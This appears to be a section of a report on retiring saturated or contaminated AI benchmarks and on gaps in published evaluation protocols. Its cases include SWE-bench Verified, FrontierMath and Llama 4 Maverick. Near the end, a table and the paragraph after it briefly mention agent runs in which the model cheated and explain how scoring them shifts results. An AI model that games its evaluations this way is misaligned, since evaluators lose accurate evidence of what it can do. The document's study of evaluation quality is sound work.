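| Saturation | The intervals for the differences between the leading agents all include zero. | After two such rounds, stop comparing vendors on this test. |
| Contamination | An agent does clearly better on claims its vendor could have seen than on similar new ones, or it can recite a claim from a hint. | Replace the exposed claims and discard that vendor's score. |
| Faulty items | Clerks recheck every failure and a random sample of passes. | Repair the claims, and suspend the test if more than 1% of its answers are wrong. |
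| A construct that no longer matters | Staff compare the test with the current work every year. | Retire the claims that test abandoned work. |
| A decision that no longer exists | Nobody can name a choice that the next result could change. | Retire the whole test. |

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, provides an example of comparing seen and unseen items. OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison is valid only if the two groups are about equally hard, and it would not detect a leak that affected both.

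How many faulty questions are acceptable in a test depends on what the test is used to decide. One analysis found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. That hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 50% with one that scores 80%, but if two models score 93% and 95%, mistakes in the answer key could determine which ranks higher.

A construct can become irrelevant even if every test item is still correct. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model finds one fact in a long document. Many real applications require a model to find several facts and reason about them, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well a model would do in them. The refund agency's whole test would lose its purpose if a new law required a human to approve every refund.

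### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when evaluators can't reliably tell the top models apart and scores are approaching its ceiling. If the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

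R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n].

Here n is the number of items. The index is

S = exp(−R²).

It equals 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high.

The usual standard error divides the variance by n, the number of test items. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results, but this makes the uncertainty much larger. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 items and the fifth-best scores 74%. The saturation index is 0.80, which counts as highly saturated. If the formula used n, the index would be 0.006, which counts as very low, and the gap between the two models would be statistically significant.

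Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, and 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When they used n instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share are no longer useful.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the difference was modest: 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula includes n. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

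Private tests fared no better than public ones. The study included only four private tests, though, and if two had been saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would have run from 15% to 85%. Keeping the items secret still protects a test from leaks, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task.

### Who decides, and by what rule?

The people best placed to retire a test often have reasons to keep it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that AI companies have little incentive to abandon tests on which their models lead, because a new test interrupts the leaderboard and can undermine earlier claims. A benchmark's creators want to protect their work and reputation. The refund agency's testing team, after two years of repairing the same claims, would be in a similar position. A company with a low score, however,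 has an incentive to get the test retired. Writing the retirement rule into the protocol before anyone knows the scores makes it harder for either side to time the retirement to its advantage.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven criteria:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, as when 95% of the items have the same answer
- a high rate of labelling errors
- an obsolete task
- assumptions that no longer hold
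- a change in what the task or its labels mean

They say the list is incomplete, and it has no criterion for withdrawing a test when the decision it was meant to inform no longer exists. They also set no numerical thresholds, preferring criteria that develop through precedent, like case law. That suits a panel that reviews many kinds of benchmark, but the incentives they describe could still influence its rulings. An organisation with a single test can write a more exact rule.

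San Joaquin and colleagues' framework allows full or partial retirement. Partial retirement removes or repairs the bad components and keeps the rest. In the analysis of MMLU, for example, 57% of the virology questions examined had errors, so the owners could withdraw that subject and keep the others. San Joaquin and colleagues think leaked items and unbalanced answers may often need only partial retirement, while an obsolete task or a failed assumption usually calls for full retirement.

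A benchmark's creators would normally withdraw it, but a government agency, an industry group or a public-interest group could act if they had disappeared or refused. For example, if a university group ran out of money and didn't answer a safety institute's request to withdraw its benchmark, the institute could wait a fixed period and then add the benchmark to a public list of retired tests. In the European Union, the AI Office could keep such a list for tests of dangerous abilities and require companies to update their published reports. Creators could appeal to independent experts.

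Outside bodies most need the power to withdraw a test when regulations refer to particular tests. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that benchmarks often go stale faster than officials can update fixed lists of them. An official list of retired tests would have the same weakness if officials reviewed it only every few years.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench, a 2023 test that asked models to fix bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the original's hidden tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. OpenAI published the result in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* in August 2024. San Joaquin and colleagues later wrote a fictional retirement notice for the original, recommending SWE-bench Verified as the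 replacement.

OpenAI meant the new test to help decide whether a model had reached the Medium level of autonomy risk in its safety framework at the time. Software engineering was a key part of that level. OpenAI still tracks coding ability under its 2025 framework, but that framework has no Medium level, so the test had already lost its original use.

OpenAI announced the withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

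The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the code, such as a function name not given in the instructions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions had left out. The other seven had various faults.

Some reports applied the percentage to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, says that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, which would be 297 of the 500. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited because a strong model often failed them, so faults that cause failures should be much more common there than in the rest. Faults that let bad code pass would mostly be among the 362 unaudited tasks.

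Even 82 faulty problems are enough to explain the slow progress. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect model would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information about that setting from a later version of the software.

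To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a judging model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview both reproduced official fixes, and Gemini did so after receiving only a problem's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

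These examples prove that all three companies' models had seen some of the problems or their solutions, but OpenAI didn't report what share of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so we can't tell how much this raised the scores. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work is plausible but goes further than the published evidence.

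OpenAI stopped reporting the score, urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced that test as harder and more resistant to contamination. OpenAI searched it for memorised answers and found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix. But the February announcement mentions no comparable audit of the new test's marking. OpenAI later carried one out, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in July. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

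Before anyone recommends a replacement test, it should pass the checks that its predecessor failed. In July, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new tests from scratch instead of naming a third test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists results for the older benchmark, now with the label "Flawed".

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath reached its ceiling for a different reason: models solved almost all of it. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 as a set of exceptionally difficult problems. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% and declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the test by then, which may account for a little of the last jump. The corrected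 tier has 41 private problems, so a score of 98% leaves one unsolved.

OpenAI used "saturated" to mean that a model had almost no room left to improve. Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, one excellent score doesn't make a test saturated. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, their index would be only about 0.1, and the test would still separate the leader from the others. A retirement rule should therefore specify whether it concerns how much the best model can still improve, how much models' scores differ, or both.

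It should also name the harness. OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 too, but that is true only with OpenAI's own memory features, not on the Standard harness.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a much harder test that Adamczewski and Bloom have since built, contains 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. Astra solved two of them (3%). If the weakest of the five models tested solved none, the saturation index would be 0.78, or "high", even though models have barely begun to solve the test. The index measures only how close the scores are to each other, so evaluators have to check separately how close the scores are to the maximum.

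Some subjects lack a supply of unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests giving up one feature of the old tests: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or a level that human experts can reach. Each change makes a new test slower or more expensive to build. Epoch's benchmarking staff suggest trying a small batch of items first to avoid finishing a test that models can already pass.

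### Reasons to keep an old test

A saturated test can still show that a model has got worse, which is the purpose of the agency's 900 fixed claims. It can also certify that a model meets a minimum standard, as a driving test does without identifying the best driver. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues that even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it shows what models can do.

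These are good reasons to keep a saturated test for limited purposes, provided the items haven't leaked. If the vendor trained its agent on the 900 claims, the agent could keep passing while getting worse at new ones. Saturation is more serious when a test is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once every leading model passes, the test can no longer support that claim, and the developer should either use a harder test or assume that the model has the ability.

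Another objection is that a company may withdraw a test because it is losing. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models, so OpenAI may have gained by abandoning SWE-bench Verified. This possible motive is a good reason to examine OpenAI's evidence closely, but it doesn't refute that evidence. OpenAI had created the benchmark, and its own model was among those that recited answers. But it chose when to run the audit and which problems to include, and it described only a few of the 82 faulty ones. With the full list, outsiders could have checked the faults and recalculated old scores on the other 418 problems.

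Retiring a test also breaks its trend line, though research on image recognition suggests that the ranking of models may survive the change. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers retrained well-known models on a deliberately different collection of images. The models ranked in the same order, although accuracy figures generally don't carry over from one dataset to another. If language models behave similarly, their ranking on a new test will usually match their ranking on the old one, unless contamination had distorted the old ranking. The refund agency needs an actual error rate, so it should do a bridging run before it retires the old test. Extending a trend line isn't a good reason to keep a contaminated test, because the line would no longer mean what it did.

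### What a retirement notice should say

San Joaquin and colleagues want a notice to give the reasons, the timetable, the alternatives and instructions for reading old results. The agency's notice might look like this:

| Entry | The agency's notice |
|---|---|
| What is ending | The use of version 2 to compare vendors |
| What may continue | Checking whether an agent meets the 5% threshold, and checking for changes after updates |
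| Reason and evidence | In two rounds, no difference between the leading agents was distinguishable from zero. The results for each claim are available to auditors. |
| Who decided | The head of the claims department, under the rule in the original protocol |
| Date | 1 March, after which the agency will accept no version 2 scores in bids |
| Old results | Error rates remain valid for version 2. Readers should not rank agents that made between 8 and 14 errors. |
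| Replacement | Version 3, with 4,900 claims. The agency has run the current agent on both versions. |
| Archive | The testing team keeps the claims, scorer and logs for audits and research. |
| Appeals | Vendors have 30 days to object, and an independent statistician reviews objections. |

The notice should appear wherever people find the test or its scores, labeled as visibly as a retraction on a scientific paper. The agency should also send it directly to the five vendors, since the one with eight errors may still be advertising that it came first.

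## How complete are the protocols in use?

The refund agency now has a written entry for every part of its protocol, from the 5% threshold to the retirement notice. Few published evaluations are nearly as complete. Researchers have counted what is missing from a shared database of scores, from the documentation of well-known benchmarks and from academic papers, and others have set out what developers' safety reports should contain.

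### What published results leave out

The widest count is in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined a community database of evaluation results with automatically written descriptions of benchmarks. By early June 2026, the collection covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It had 50,461 entries, each giving one model's result on one benchmark by one metric.

For most tests, the basic fields were only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could produce. For tests of agents, they also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of all entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

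Readers can seldom check one report against another, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party. Where several organisations reported results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

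The 51.9% is a rough figure for a small and unusual set of results. The 5% limit is fixed, with no adjustment for chance, and on a test of 100 questions it is only five questions. The software that matches different names for the same thing was right for 77.4% of a sample of benchmark names, so some groups may mix results from two different tests. One of the widest gaps is on MMLU-Pro, where two organisations gave Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model.

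*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older audit of the benchmarks themselves, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. At least two people read each benchmark's website, paper and code. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any measure of uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for repeating the original results, and four more had a script for only some of those results. MMLU, one of the most widely quoted tests at the time, received the lowest score. Model developers reported MMLU results next to results from much better benchmarks without mentioning the difference in quality.

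*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574. The full text was available for 4,766 of these.

Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Just 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model, such as reasoning, tools and prompting strategy.

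The papers also tested old models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to the best available model grew by about four points with each year of publication.

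Few papers date their tests, so the researchers usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.8 points if they assumed no delay and 3.8 if they assumed a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.5. Papers do lag behind, but nobody can say precisely how far until more of them report their test dates.

### Missing disclosure or missing work?

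A blank field can mean that nobody did the work, that someone did it but didn't report it, or that they reported it where the auditors didn't look. Sometimes the field doesn't apply. For example, several reasoning models don't let users set a temperature.

The place where auditors look makes a large difference. In abstracts, only 2.2% of papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the share in full texts. Anyone who judged researchers by the abstracts alone would greatly overstate how much they leave out. (Many readers do see only the abstract, so the lower figure is still a fair measure of what reaches them.)

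Evaluation Cards, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, defines 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results. The median benchmark had only three of them filled in (10.7%). But many of the fields are filled from automatically written descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The low median therefore probably reflects the two-thirds of benchmarks that the software hadn't yet described, and it is weak evidence of how well creators documented their benchmarks.

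No benchmark had an entry in the fields for a link to a registered plan or for whether the benchmark is still maintained. The platform shows maintenance status only if developers choose to supply it, so the 0% rate doesn't show that nobody maintains or retires benchmarks.

Frontier Lag shows that a missing version number can make a paper look more out of date than it is, because auditors have to assume which model was used. Among papers from 2025, 810 of 8,775 had GPT-3.5 or an older model as their best model, but only 174 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others wrote just "ChatGPT", which the researchers took to mean a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. Someone who used ChatGPT in 2025 probably got a newer model. When the researchers instead chose the model according to the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 points to about 9.

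How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how often those who take a step report it. Suppose half of all vendors check whether their agent saw the test claims in training, and no vendor lies about it. If 90% of those that check say so, a silent vendor has only about a 9% chance of having checked. If 20% say so, the chance is 44%. At the disclosure rates in these audits, silence about most settings is closer to the second case. The refund agency should ask the vendor, and treat a refusal to answer as much stronger evidence that it didn't check than an omission from the report.

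An outsider can't repeat a test without its token limit, whether the evaluators forgot to set one or forgot to report it. The difference matters for deciding whether a score is wrong, which none of these audits can establish. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues didn't try to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure, though Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks comes closer to doing so. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any paper's tests on newer models, which might also have failed them.

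A completed field can also mislead. If a vendor fills in "uncertainty" with error bars that don't account for the choice of claims, the entry still counts as complete.

### Four incomplete protocols

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new open model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). People had voted on an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which Meta didn't release. When LM Arena later ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

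This protocol is missing an item under administration, an exact model version that matches the product. Meta used the word "experimental", and a note to its chart mentioned the tuning, but customers had no score for the released model and no description of how it differed from the tested one. They would naturally conclude that anyone who downloaded Maverick would get the second-best chat model in the world. LM Arena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The refund agency would face the same problem if a vendor ran its test with one agent and delivered another, so the agency's record requires the dated version.

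In the same month, OpenAI published results for o3 and o4-mini that used an incomplete set of tasks. It reported that o3 solved 69.1% of SWE-bench Verified, but it had run only the 477 of 500 problems that worked on its own infrastructure. A footnote disclosed this, but readers who missed it would compare 69.1% directly with other companies' scores on all 500.

On the full set, o3 would have scored between 65.9%, if it had failed all 23 missing problems, and 70.5%, if it had solved them all. A model with 67% on the full set could rank above or below it. OpenAI had handled the same gap better two days earlier in its announcement of GPT-4.1, where it explained that the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the 23 problems counted as failures. A similar sentence would have been enough to fix the omission for o3, and the possible error was small anyway.

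Many academic papers describe the system they tested too briefly and then draw a conclusion about a much larger class of systems. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example because they chose not to name real ones. In it, researchers in 2026 give GPT-4o mini clinical cases with plain prompts, no reasoning and no tools, and their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads the abstract will reasonably think that current AI can't diagnose patients, although the study tested only one small, old model under those conditions.

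The missing parts are elicitation and a conclusion limited to what was tested. According to the audit, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general (95% interval 47% to 58%), and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. The exact share depends on judgment. The two authors labelled a sample, and a language model settled their disagreements. One author's labels alone would have put the share at 50.2%, and the other's at 58.6%.

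This habit can make AI look better than it is, as well as worse. A school that reads "AI improves tutoring" in an abstract may buy a cheap product that has little in common with the system in the study. The audit tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, and found no clear difference.

The fourth protocol, from OpenAI's safety testing, is a modified version of ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI included it in the system card, the report it published with o3 and o4-mini. As McCaslin and colleagues note, OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. OpenAI compared the models' answers with those of scientists with doctorates. It concluded from all the evidence together that neither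 model had reached the High level of risk, but the card gave no ProtocolQA score that would have changed that conclusion or triggered a particular safeguard.

The decision link is missing here. Suppose a model answers 40% of such questions correctly and a typical scientist answers 50%. One reader could conclude that the model is safe because it does worse than an expert, and another that it is dangerous because a novice who could answer only 5% alone now has help that is right 40% of the time. OpenAI may well have had an internal rule, or may have weighed the result sensibly without one, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any result would have delayed the release.

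McCaslin and colleagues developed the STREAM reporting standard with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to address this gap. Under STREAM, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their overall conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether staff disagreed about them. The requirements apply only to the report, so a developer could meet them all with a poor test.

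### The case against long checklists

There are good reasons to resist the obvious response to these gaps, which is a longer form. Forms take time to fill in. If each of Evaluation Cards' 28 fields took ten minutes, one benchmark would take nearly five hours, and the 118 benchmarks for which the collection has GPT-5 results would take about 550. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues add that manual documentation of this kind has never been widely adopted.

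A benchmark can also score well on a long checklist by meeting the easy criteria and missing an important one. *BetterBench* gives equal weight to every criterion within a stage of a benchmark's life cycle. Its implementation stage has 11 criteria, each worth up to 15 points, and it considers an average of 10 reasonably good. A benchmark that ignored uncertainty completely but fully met the other ten criteria would still average 13.6. *BetterBench* argues that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is better than one that meets none. That is true, but a buyer who sees 13.6 out of 15 won't know that the benchmark lacks the uncertainty estimates needed to tell whether the top two models differ at all.

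An example question in a safety report could also help an attacker if it is about making a virus more dangerous. Requirements that a large company can meet may exclude a small research group, as Reuel, Hardy and colleagues concede about their own criterion that domain experts take part. Testing the newest models also costs money, which may be one reason academics use old ones, though Gringras and Salahshoor didn't measure how much cost contributes.

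It is unclear from this evidence whether reporting guidelines work. Medicine has more of them than most fields, and 28% of its papers gave the date of the test, compared with 5% in coding. But medical papers were no more likely to report all the applicable settings (1.3%, compared with 2.4% in coding). This may be because the medical guidelines were written for clinical trials and prediction models and don't cover reasoning modes or tools. Other differences between the fields could explain the figures equally well.

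Tiered disclosure is the best way to handle hazardous detail. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive material out of the public report if it gives the material to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that party. Readers still have to trust the third party, so the statement should specify what the party examined. For example, "We read all 200 questions and agree that they cover the hardest steps" is much more useful than "we reviewed the evaluation".

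Software can do much of the work. Most facts about a benchmark stay the same whichever model takes the test, so its creators need to write them down only once, and the harness already has the temperature, the token limit and the date. Evaluation Cards draws on existing records instead of asking evaluators to fill in another form, and can rebuild its whole collection in under 20 minutes. But software can't recover what nobody recorded. It also misses decisions made along the way, such as changes made after a pilot run, so evaluators still need a registered plan of the kind PREP-Eval describes to cover them.

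A short minimum set helps small teams most. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences. Doing so would have prevented the misleading abstract about diagnosis, but it wouldn't have supplied a threshold for ProtocolQA or revealed the 23 missing coding problems.

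### Which omissions do the most harm?

An omission does most harm when it can change the reader's conclusion and leaves no sign that anything is missing. The audits mostly count fields that are easy to count, which gives a different order:

| Omission | How common it is | How far it can change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| What each result would lead to | Not counted | The same score can justify opposite decisions. |
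| Which model version the evaluators tested | Not counted across all fields | Llama 4 Maverick came second or 32nd. |
| Tools and scaffold | Tool use is missing from 94% of full papers on models that can use tools. | Changing the scaffold moved one model's SWE-bench Verified score by up to 15 points. |
| How failed, skipped or cheating runs count | Not counted | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270. |
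| Any measure of uncertainty | Missing from 14 of 24 benchmarks | Chance differences decide a ranking. |
| Temperature | Missing from 94% of entries | In Epoch AI's study, prompt and temperature together made no statistically clear difference. |

The most harmful omission is probably the link between the score and the developer's decision, because a reader can't reconstruct it. An outsider with the logs can work out which tools an agent had or rescore the runs in which it cheated, but nobody can recover afterwards what the developer would have done if the score had been ten points higher. The next most harmful omission is the exact system tested, since every other detail describes the wrong system if the version is wrong. Temperature is among the least important details. The token limit, which Evaluation Cards counts alongside temperature, matters more because a low limit can hide an ability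 on long tasks.

This order is a judgment based on a few well-documented cases. The largest effects in the table come from cases that attracted attention because the effects were large, so typical omissions will have smaller effects. A better ranking would require taking a random sample of evaluations, getting the missing details from the evaluators, and counting how often each detail changed a conclusion.

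Even so, the order suggests a minimum that any team could afford. For version 2 of its test, the refund agency could write:

> We tested the 3 March version of the vendor's agent at its highest reasoning effort, with the vendor's prompt and a copy of the customer database. The agent tried each of 1,600 claims once. We drew the claims at random from last year's archive and added duplicates. A program checked the amount and the recipient. The agent answered every claim and got 56 wrong (3.5%, 95% interval 2.7% to 4.5%). We will let it work without review if the whole interval is below 5%, and test again when the model or the rules change.

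That is about 100 words, and it leaves out the temperature, the funding and the names of the markers, which all belong in the full protocol. An official deciding whether to release a model that could help attackers should insist on the full version, with the hazardous parts held by an independent institute. In a vendor's brochure or a paper's abstract, a paragraph like this would have exposed the problem in each of the four cases above.
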